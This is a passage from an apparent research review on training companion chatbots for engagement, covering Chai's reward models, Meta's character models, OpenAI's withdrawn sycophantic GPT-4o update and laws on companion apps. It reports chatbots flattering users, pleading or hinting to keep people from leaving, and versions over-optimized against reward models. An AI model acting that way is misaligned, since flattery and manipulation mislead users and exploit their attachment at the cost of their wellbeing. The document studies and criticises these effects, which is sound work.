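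The researchers described the four profiles as exploratory in the first version of the paper. The main comparisons between friendly and cold chatbots followed a plan they had published in advance, and gave similar results when they analyzed the data in other ways. The evidence that friendliness increased separation distress and the desire for future companionship is therefore stronger than the evidence that 23.0% of people were becoming dependent.

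No one appears to have published a direct replication or a detailed reply. The nearest related work concerns people's preference for AI over human support. In two experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Because they chose immediately afterwards, the researchers ran a month-long follow-up with OpenAI in which people used AI daily for personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

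*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* describes substantial changes in preference for AI over a person among people assigned personal or open-ended topics, even though they used an ordinary assistant not set up for emotional support. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that repeated use increases the desire for AI companionship. The paper's result does not test whether wanting separates from liking, because a preference for AI can grow along with enjoyment.

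### What a first conversation cannot show

The results on liking matter for how companies train chatbots, even if the evidence on wanting is weak. Developers commonly ask people which replies they prefer and train the model to produce more like them. Kirk and colleagues argue that these preferences overstate how much people will approve of a friendly chatbot in the long run, because they usually come from single conversations.

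After one session, the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging. After twenty, the difference was 4 points, so a developer who relied on the first session would have overestimated the later advantage almost threefold. The gap closed by about 0.36 points per session, and at that rate it would disappear after another 11 sessions. But people may get used to a chatbot quickly at first and then more slowly, so the relationship-seeking versions could keep a small advantage indefinitely.

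This result does not directly test the training methods it is meant to criticize. Each participant used only one version of the chatbot and rated whole conversations, whereas people who supply training data usually compare two replies to the same message. The friendly versions were also still ahead on engagingness at the end, so a developer who cared only about engagingness would make the same choice from first or later impressions.

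The choice can change when friendliness competes with another quality. Suppose a colder chatbot explains things more clearly, which is worth 6 points to users in every session. The friendly chatbot wins a first-session test by 11 − 6 = 5 points but loses by 6 − 4 = 2 points by the twentieth session, so a company that tested only first conversations would choose the chatbot its regular users like less.

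## Training a companion chatbot on how long people keep talking

Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, trained its system on whether people kept talking, without asking them which chatbot they liked. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and its results. The chatbot was tiny by today's standards, but the paper is an unusually open account of an engagement-based training target, meaning one that counts more or longer use as success.

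### From behavior to labels

Chai's users talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In 2023 the replies came from GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers used a version trained further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made the replies bland.

The next step would usually have been to pay people to rank replies. Irvine and colleagues considered this slow and expensive, so they took their labels from what users did. A reply got a 1 if it seemed to have engaged the user and a 0 if not, and they tried three ways of deciding:

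- **Continuation:** the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages.
- **No retry:** the user did not press the regenerate button.
- **Star rating:** the user gave the reply at least a set number of stars out of four. The app asked for ratings on 5% of replies.

The continuation label worked best with a threshold of two messages, meaning that a reply gets a 1 if the user sends at least two more messages after it and a 0 otherwise. The label ignores the reason for leaving, so if someone sends ten messages and stops because their train has arrived, the last two replies still get a 0.

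The researchers then trained versions of GPT-2, a smaller language model, as reward models, which score chatbot replies. Each one read the latest part of a conversation and estimated the probability that the newest reply would get a 1. The training data came from a collection of 50 million partial conversations.

For each message, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent only the one with the highest score. This left GPT-J itself unchanged. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four made conversations about 14% longer but needed four times as much computing. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

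### What the live tests found

The company tested the reward models by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without one. Most tests lasted about 12 hours and measured the average number of messages a user sent per conversation. The most informative test ran for 30 days with new users and also measured retention, the share of users who were active on a given day after their first conversation. The table compares each reward model with the same chatbot without one.

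| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would normally have been active on day 30, the best version would have kept about 130. The paper does not give the actual number. Its abstract mentions conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest increase in its tables is 51%. A few results in the text are still placeholders.

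Favoring replies predicted to keep users talking lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 percentage points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, how long people talk and whether they return seem to be partly separate. Avoiding replies that users would ask to replace did more to bring people back, perhaps because such a request is a kind of complaint.

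None of these tests measured enjoyment. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. The app was already collecting star ratings, and they used these to train some reward models, but they did not report whether the new systems received higher ratings.

The ratings might not have been very informative, because 84% were the maximum of four stars. Reward models that predicted whether a rating would be at least two stars or at least three lengthened conversations by 9% and 10% respectively, but one that predicted four stars had no clear effect. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking the best ones.

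### Chai and Meta since then

Chai's next paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used the same measures of success. The app picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. People spent more time with this mixture than with any of the three models alone, or with a much larger model from OpenAI. The researchers measured only retention and time spent, but concluded that users found the mixture "more engaging, entertaining and useful".

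That result is also relevant to unpredictable rewards. If only average quality mattered, a mixture of models should do about as well as the average of its parts, so variety may have helped. But the models also built on each other's replies, which could have made the conversations better. Without a measure of enjoyment, we cannot tell whether the variety made people like the chats more or only want more of them.

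According to CHAI's *Strategic Round II*, a new training method increased engagement by 15% in March 2025. That November, the company began training larger models "with the goal of increasing user revenue and screentime", and after it released new models in December, screen time and revenue each rose by 25%. A CHAI (2025) press release says its users spend 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT's users and presents this as evidence of superior engagement. More recently, CHAI's *AI Post Training* describes training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and links to a talk about "optimizing for user retention".

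CHAI explains its reasoning in *Applied Research*, which states that metrics such as engagement and monetization increase only when the AI gets better. The experiments on delayed goodbyes contradict this, because a hint about something left unsaid kept people chatting without making them expect more enjoyment. In a July 2026 press release republished by the radio station KBEW 98 Country, Chai's founder said the company also wants its safety system to protect users' "long-term wellbeing". The challenges he named were moderating what users create and making the models safe.

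*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model behind the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Week-long tests measured breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which reflects how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the existing one, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

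Meta trained its main reward model on the choices of annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The researchers also trained models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but they judged these predictions too easy to exploit and used them only to help choose training examples. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to get thumbs-ups would learn to flatter, as OpenAI had found with ChatGPT.

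Meta optimized version 12 too heavily for its reward model's scores. On examples from user conversations, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. Yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Meta responded by aiming to keep the share of replies scored higher below 65%.

This safeguard catches replies that score well on the reward model but not on measured engagement. A new version that made people talk more but enjoy it less would pass the same test.

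### Why the target follows decision utility

A continuation label records a choice, because the user either goes on talking or leaves. A model that learns to predict these labels is therefore learning about decision utility. Let D be how much more weight continuing carries than leaving. The same kind of formula that Gunschera and colleagues used for TikTok turns this into a probability:

chance of continuing = 1 / (1 + e^−D)

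An accurate reward model learns to predict this chance for each candidate reply. Since a higher D always means a higher chance, the reply with the highest score also has the highest D.

The labels do not show why D is high. Suppose D = E + X, where E is the enjoyment the user expects from continuing and X is the effect of everything else, such as curiosity, politeness or an urge triggered by a cue. One reply has an E of 2 and an X of 0, so D is 2 and the user continues 88% of the time. Another has an E of 1 and an X of 1.5, so D is 2.5 and the user continues 92% of the time. The app sends the second reply, even though the user expects half as much enjoyment from continuing.

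If X is the same for every candidate, the app will choose the reply the user is expected to enjoy most. X may be roughly the same in the middle of an ordinary conversation, but this is much less likely after a goodbye, when one reply lets the user leave and another says there is "one more thing". If the user then sends two more messages, Chai's method gives the hint a 1, as it would a clingy reply that provoked two angry messages.

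There is no direct evidence that Chai's reward model learned such tricks. In the audit of how companion apps reply to goodbyes, Chai's app gave manipulative replies less often than the other four apps that used them. But this kind of training can favor manipulation even if the company doesn't intend it.

Training on return visits has the same limitation, because opening an app the next day is also a choice. The delay gives disappointing chats time to lower the user's expectations, so E should be more accurate, but X can still include habit, loneliness or a notification.

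### When minutes and enjoyment disagree

Suppose a company tests two styles of storytelling. In one, the chatbot finishes an episode in each session. In the other, it always stops at a cliffhanger.

| Per user, per week | Complete episodes | Cliffhangers |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 6 |
| Minutes per session | 20 | 15 |
| Total minutes | 60 | 90 |
| Average enjoyment during use, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 5 |

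Users spend more total minutes on cliffhangers than on complete episodes (90 versus 60) but enjoy them less on average (5 versus 7). If users rated the cliffhangers 8 instead of 5, cliffhangers would rank first on both measures. The two rankings differ only when the style that takes up more time is also less enjoyable on average.

Average enjoyment is also an imperfect measure, because it would favor a chatbot that gave people one delightful minute a week. Multiplying minutes by enjoyment gives 420 points for complete episodes and 450 for cliffhangers, so cliffhangers come out ahead again. But the extra 30 minutes added only 30 points, or 1 point per minute. If the user would otherwise have spent that half hour on something they rate 6, they would get 420 + 180 = 600 points with complete episodes, compared with 450 with cliffhangers.

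### A model of two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modeled this kind of trade-off mathematically. In their model, a company wants only to make its users better off but can see only how much they use its product. The model was built for feeds of posts and videos, but it can also describe a chatbot if each reply is treated as an item in the feed.

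In the model, each user has two decision systems. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. System 2 decides whether to open the app, but whenever an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next item automatically.

The model uses four quantities:

- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
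- **W** is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- **p** is the chance that an item makes system 1 continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W because the user could be doing something else. This gives:

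use = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Raising p therefore increases use and reduces benefit. For example, let v be 3, W be 1 and q be 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the user stops visiting because system 2 expects a visit to do more harm than good, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Until then, a company that measured only the length of visits would have thought it was steadily improving the app.

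Longer visits can also mean that the user benefits more. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.8, the user again sees five items on average, but the benefit is 10. The company would see an average visit length of 5 in both cases and could not tell from the length whether each visit was worth 1 or 10 to the user.

Moreishness is not always bad either, since replies that are hard to resist may also be better. If v rises by 2 × p in the same example, benefit rises from 4 when p is 0 to 5 when p is 0.5. It then falls back to 4 when p is 0.75, while use keeps rising.

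Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the design that maximizes use is worse for users than another available design, it is more moreish, or it holds system 2's interest for longer while providing less value per item. A chatbot that reveals a recipe one step at a time could do the latter without appealing to anyone's impulses.

They also proved that maximizing use does little harm when no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value. For example, suppose p is never above 0.05, v is always within 0.1 of 3, and users would see ten items under the design that is best for them. Maximizing use would then reduce their benefit by at most about 2.2 units, from roughly 20.

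### How well the model fits chatbots

In this model, benefit means what system 2 values, which is not the same as enjoyment. The model is therefore closer to the temptation that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured than to incentive salience. It also leaves out habit and sensitization, because it assumes past use does not change future desire.

Chatting may be less automatic than scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that having to choose the next item interrupts system 1. A chatbot user usually has to write something before the next reply appears, which gives them a chance to stop, although someone absorbed in a role-play may not take it.

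The model gives some support to Chai's approach. Because system 2 decides whether to open the app, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching how many people visit as well as how long they stay. Long visits by a shrinking number of people would be a warning sign. In Chai's test, conversation length and retention rose with all three targets, which suggests users were getting more of what they wanted.

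However, this assumes that people think before they open the app. If a notification can trigger an urge to open it, return visits may rise for the same reason that visits get longer. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user comes across one platform's videos on another site and system 2 has no chance to prevent them from watching.

### The case for engagement data

Companies have good reasons to use engagement data. Every reply in a conversation produces a label at no extra cost, so companies can collect millions of labels, which surveys could not easily supply. Irvine and colleagues found that training the reward model on ten times as much data improved conversation length by 11 percentage points, whereas making the model ten times larger improved it by 5.

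Behavior is also harder to fake than a survey answer. A person can tick "very satisfied" without thinking, but a long conversation with a chatbot takes time. People's judgments of replies are noisy too. When three of Meta's annotators judged the same pairs of replies, trained reward models matched their choice about 71% of the time on pairs where all three agreed, but matched one randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time across all pairs.

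Engagement often reflects real value as well. McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026) studied a mental health app in *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* and found that people who were more satisfied with a session were more likely to return (odds ratio 1.34). An effect of that size would raise a 50% chance of returning to about 57%. This is evidence that whether people return partly reflects their satisfaction, but also depends on many other things.

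The same behavior can mean different things in different settings. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) describes a robot that stood beside the floor map in a shopping mall to guide visitors, who often just chatted with it. A long conversation could mean that a visitor was enjoying the robot's company or that they still could not find the shop they wanted.

Continued use does not prove that people are benefiting either. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice and found that those who used chatbots more intensively at first also tended to do so later (a standardized coefficient of 0.43). These people also turned to chatbots more for company and told them more about themselves. Yet the study links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. These are correlations, but a company that looked only at retention would count all of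 these users as successes.

### Asking people how it was

Surveys are scarce, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check engagement data rather than replace it. A company could ask people how satisfied they are after short and long sessions. In the model, the longest sessions bring more benefit as they get longer if system 2's interest tends to outlast system 1's pull (q is greater than p), and less if the pull tends to outlast the interest. If satisfaction fell as the longest sessions got longer, the company would know not to train for length.

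A company could instead train on ratings that it collects a day or a week later. By then, curiosity about a cliffhanger has faded and the user knows whether staying up late was worth it. Delayed ratings might also correct for first impressions, which exaggerated the appeal of friendly chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But a delayed rating measures remembered utility, which is biased toward how the conversation ended. It also covers the whole conversation, so the company has to guess which of, say, 40 replies affected it.

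Asking people to rate their experience during use comes closer to measuring experienced utility. The TikTok experiments show that such ratings can detect a worse product even when people's willingness to work for it hardly changes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* used expected enjoyment for a similar purpose. The researchers reasoned that if pleasure explained why people stayed after a chatbot responded manipulatively to their goodbye, the tactic's effect might reflect enjoyment more than coercion.

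But frequent questions are annoying, and each one interrupts the experience it is meant to measure. A chatbot trained on the answers could learn to flatter people or avoid unwelcome advice. If it could predict when a question was coming, it might also learn to be especially charming just beforehand. Asking at random moments would make the questions harder to predict, but the chatbot could still learn to flatter people.

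Both kinds of rating can also improve when unhappy users leave. Suppose 60 people rate a chatbot 8 and 40 rate it 3, for an average of 6. If 30 of the unhappy users quit, the average rises to about 7.3 even though nobody likes the chatbot any better. To avoid this, a company would have to collect ratings from everyone who started using the chatbot, including people who have deleted the app.

### Limits and endorsed returns

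Another approach is to ask users how much time they want to spend and count anything above that against the chatbot. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the excess is p/(1 − p), so it measures moreishness directly. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment shows that many people will set limits on their social media use if a researcher helps them, and that the limits reduce use. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest tracking who asks for breaks. If more people ask for breaks as a company increases engagement, the extra use is probably unwanted.

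A company could defeat this measure by hiding the setting or suggesting a high limit. A companion could also plead for ten more minutes until the user raised the limit. Even without such interference, a limit shows only how much someone wants to use the chatbot, not how good the conversations are. And a chatbot that nobody used would never exceed anyone's limit, so staying within limits can't be the only goal.

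A stricter target would count a return visit only if the user later says they are glad they came back. In the storytelling example, suppose users are glad of 90% of their visits for complete episodes and 40% of those for cliffhangers. Complete episodes then score 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 a week and cliffhangers 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, which reverses the ranking by visits. But if users were glad of half their cliffhanger visits, cliffhangers would score 3.0 and rank first again, even though users regretted three visits a week. Subtracting regretted visits would fix this, giving 3 − 3 = 0 for cliffhangers and 2.7 − 0.3 = 2.4 for complete episodes.

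Endorsement comes closest to measuring whether people stand by their choice, but it relies on their ability to judge it. People may defend an evening they have already spent, or feel disloyal telling the app they regret seeing their companion. The most attached users might endorse every visit. A companion could encourage such answers by asking, just before it says good night, whether the user is glad they came. The company could reduce the pressure by asking the next day, outside the chat and without the character's name or picture, though it would probably get fewer answers.

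## ChatGPT's 2025 update and the rules against rewarding engagement

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT after tests in which users liked the new version's replies and came back to it more often. Within days the company withdrew the update because the chatbot flattered people too much. OpenAI has since stated how it judges ChatGPT's success. Lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots, but California dropped the part of its bill that came closest to addressing how companies train them.

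### The April update

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. To train a model, the company gives it prompts, scores its replies with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. These signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

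A modest shift in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI had also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. A few days earlier, in a shorter account titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendly chatbots lost more than half of their early advantage in engagingness within a month, which illustrates the risk of relying on short-term feedback.

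Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the standard tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that OpenAI had tested several candidate versions of the update on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success at the company.

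The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy had not come up explicitly in its hands-on testing. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said HH had felt off, and the reporters describe it as too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. If the employees are right, the testers had noticed the qualities that may have brought people back.

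OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday the company decided to withdraw it. That night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The previous version was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but OpenAI did not want to lose that version's improvements in math, science and coding.

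### Why did people come back?

In the A/B test, users preferred HH to the existing version and returned more often, so there was no sign that wanting and liking had diverged. The simplest explanation is that people enjoyed the flattering replies and came back for them. However, no published account of the test mentions asking users how much they enjoyed their chats or how strong an urge they felt to start one. The return visits show only that decision utility rose. HH also differed from the existing version in several ways, so some people may have returned because it used memory better or gave more current answers.

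The complaints after the release came from OpenAI's most vocal users, whereas the test averaged over everyone who took part, so the complaints do not prove that most users disliked HH. People may also enjoy being told once that their idea is brilliant but be irritated by the twentieth time, and a short test could miss that irritation.

Later experiments asked people which chatbot they would use again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes one where 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than those who picked another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

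*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that extra sycophancy made a chatbot slightly less appealing. In the experiment, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, usually after consulting a chatbot. Participants did not know which model they were using or what instructions it had. The table shows how two differences between the chatbots affected people's responses.

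| Comparison | Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | Wanted the same chatbot next time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sycophancy against the ordinary version | −0.03 points | −1.5 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-4o | +0.12 points | +5.6 percentage points |

The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations in its responses supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the extra-sycophantic version. People may therefore like some flattery but not more than they already get. The topic could also matter, because people probably value feeling understood more in a personal conversation than when making an investment decision.

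In both of Conlon and Schwardmann's comparisons, enjoyment and the wish to use the chatbot again moved in the same direction, as one would expect if people choose chatbots they like. But the conversations were short, so the results cannot show whether the two would still move together after months of use.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours a day in the spring and summer of 2025. They found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Harm alone does not show whether a person had stopped enjoying the chats. For example, ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and someone who believes this may find every conversation thrilling.

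### The protests over GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it within days after users protested. The following January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

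*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui," so for that person another model with the same memories would not have been a replacement.

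Some users were angry that they had no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief or attachment. Lai links this to reactance, a tendency to resist when someone takes away a freedom. A user who had been losing interest in GPT-4o might have demanded it back just because OpenAI had removed it.

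*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Activity peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement. About 40% of the posts with interpretable content gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing its removal. A language model sorted these reasons into categories, with up to two per post.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
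|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

These figures describe a small and very active group. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts per account, and those Lai studied came from only 381. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go, or who hardly noticed, had little reason to use the hashtag.

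Neither researcher reports a category for people who wanted to stop using GPT-4o but could not, and the protesters publicly asked for more access. Some may have had mixed feelings they did not post about. Still, the protests are better evidence that people valued GPT-4o than that they felt trapped by it.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied how communities of users react when companies change or remove companions. It used classifiers that detect signs of distress to analyze 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments written around the time of 19 such events. When a change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by about 6%.

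The reaction was worse when the change removed something that users relied on to maintain the relationship. Compared with other changes, the odds of suicidal language rose by an additional 46% and the odds of loneliness by an additional 35%. Do and colleagues classify the withdrawal of GPT-4o as this kind of change, but not the sycophantic update, because users still had the same model after it. Their results combine many platforms, so they do not show how large the reaction to either event was.

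After the more disruptive changes, anxiety, depression and stress also declined faster. The researchers followed each community for only two weeks, and a decline could mean that people were recovering or had found a replacement, or that the most upset users had stopped posting.

### Telling attachment, benefit and compulsion apart

A person may be distressed at losing a chatbot because they were attached to it, because it helped them, or because they could no longer stop using it. Posts written that week look much the same in all three cases.

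When OpenAI gave notice in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o, it had a chance to study a break from a companion without paying users to take one. The company could have asked GPT-4o users about their enjoyment, their urges and any attempts to cut down, then removed the model a month earlier for a randomly chosen half of them, with support for anyone at risk.

If people who lost GPT-4o early were worse off by the end of that month, the model had probably been benefiting them. Compulsive users might instead feel strong urges at first but later be relieved that it was gone.

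Attachment is harder to separate from benefit, because a loved companion may also be a helpful one. A blind comparison in which GPT-4o and a successor had the same name and memories would help. If people grieved for GPT-4o but could not tell the two apart, they were attached to its identity more than to the quality of its replies. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred GPT-5.2 in a blind comparison, but probably few of them had a long relationship with GPT-4o.

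Zhao and colleagues came closest to measuring what happens after a loss, by studying a two-week break from AI assistants. Two weeks after the break ended, the people who had taken it felt more competent and more autonomous than the comparison group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference had been significant when the break ended. But these people had agreed to the break and knew it was temporary. Someone who loses a companion for good, without being asked, could react very differently.

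### What developers say they aim for

In August 2025, three days before it introduced GPT-5, OpenAI described its goals in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in the app often means ChatGPT worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to."

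The April update is a counterexample to that last inference, because people were more likely to return to HH, the version OpenAI then withdrew as too sycophantic. Return visits are a better measure than minutes of use in one respect, since a person who got a useful answer quickly may well come back. But people also return for other reasons, such as a taste for praise.

The same statement announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, safety researchers had suggested them months earlier, after the study with MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not act on the idea until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

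Commercial pressure continued after the statement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue such a goal by making its chatbot more useful, but it can also pursue it in other ways.

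OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the 2025 update. The rule did not prevent the release because nobody had turned it into a test that the model had to pass. OpenAI has since promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

Anthropic addresses compulsion more directly in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a person because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. This is close to the distinction between benefit and compulsive use. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, but that does not show that the training succeeds. Finding out would require asking users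 why they return.

### What outsiders can check

Companies publish some measures of emotional reliance. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and reported that 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT." With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. Outsiders cannot recalculate the figure without access to the conversations. It also measures attachment, which can be strong in someone who loves the chats and doesn't want to stop.

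Researchers can test a chatbot's replies without the company's help. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT laboratory that had studied ChatGPT's users found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises much better than its predecessor but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

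Such tests can detect flattery, pleading and bad advice, but not which signals the company trained on, how much weight each had or which candidate version it chose because users came back to it. The public knows about users' return visits to HH because employees told reporters.

### How California dropped its engagement clause

California's SB 243 was originally meant to regulate some of these incentives. The version that the state Senate Judiciary Committee considered would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent a companion chatbot from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" and from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates."

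The clause was still in the bill when it reached the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which passed the bill 11 to 1 despite opposition from a coalition of trade groups. An analysis for the next committee, published by the California Legislature, called the unpredictable rewards a "variable reinforcement schedule," a broader term that includes the variable-ratio schedules of slot machines.

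A marked-up digest from the California Legislature shows that legislators then replaced the clause with a requirement to tell users that they are talking to an AI. By September 4, 2025, the summary of the amended bill, *SB 243* (California Legislature, 2025), covered disclosure, protections for minors and the handling of suicidal thoughts. The governor approved the final text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), on October 13.

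The enacted law has these main requirements:

- **Disclosure:** companies must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human.
- **Self-harm:** companies must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services.
- **Minors:** companies must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. When they know a user is a minor, they must also give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break.

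People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

The part about unpredictable rewards would have been hard to apply. It fits the card draws in some companion apps, but a chatbot's replies also vary in quality, so a court would have had to decide whether a good reply counts as a "reward."

Dropping the part about engagement was the greater loss. If a company trained its chatbot on whether people kept talking, as Chai did, a court could reasonably have asked what it had done to stop the chatbot from encouraging more use. But the wording was also too broad, because it made no exception for encouragement that helps people. It could have covered a chatbot that reminded someone to practice their Spanish or return for the next exercise in a course of therapy.

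### China's draft rules

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for comment that prohibited providers of human-like AI services from making it a design goal to replace users' social interaction, control their psychology or induce addiction and dependence. The draft also required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Services offering emotional companionship had to provide an easy way to leave and could not obstruct users who wanted to stop.

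The rule on leaving would cover the pleas and hints some companion apps use after a user says goodbye, whether the company planned them or they emerged from training. A two-hour reminder would reach only people with very long sessions, such as some of the teenagers who posted about Character.AI.

The rule bans training a chatbot with the goal of making users dependent, but a company could defeat the rule's purpose without violating it. A developer that trains on return visits can truthfully say that it wanted a useful product and that any dependence is a side effect. To prove otherwise, a regulator would need internal documents or evidence that the company had seen signs of dependence and continued anyway.

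### Which rules reach the training target?

The table compares the policies and laws by whether they would affect what a company trains its chatbot to do.

| Policy or law | What it addresses | Does it reach the training target? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August 2025 statement | time spent and clicks as measures of success | partly, but return visits still count |
| Anthropic's constitution | people returning out of compulsion | yes, though outsiders cannot verify the effect |
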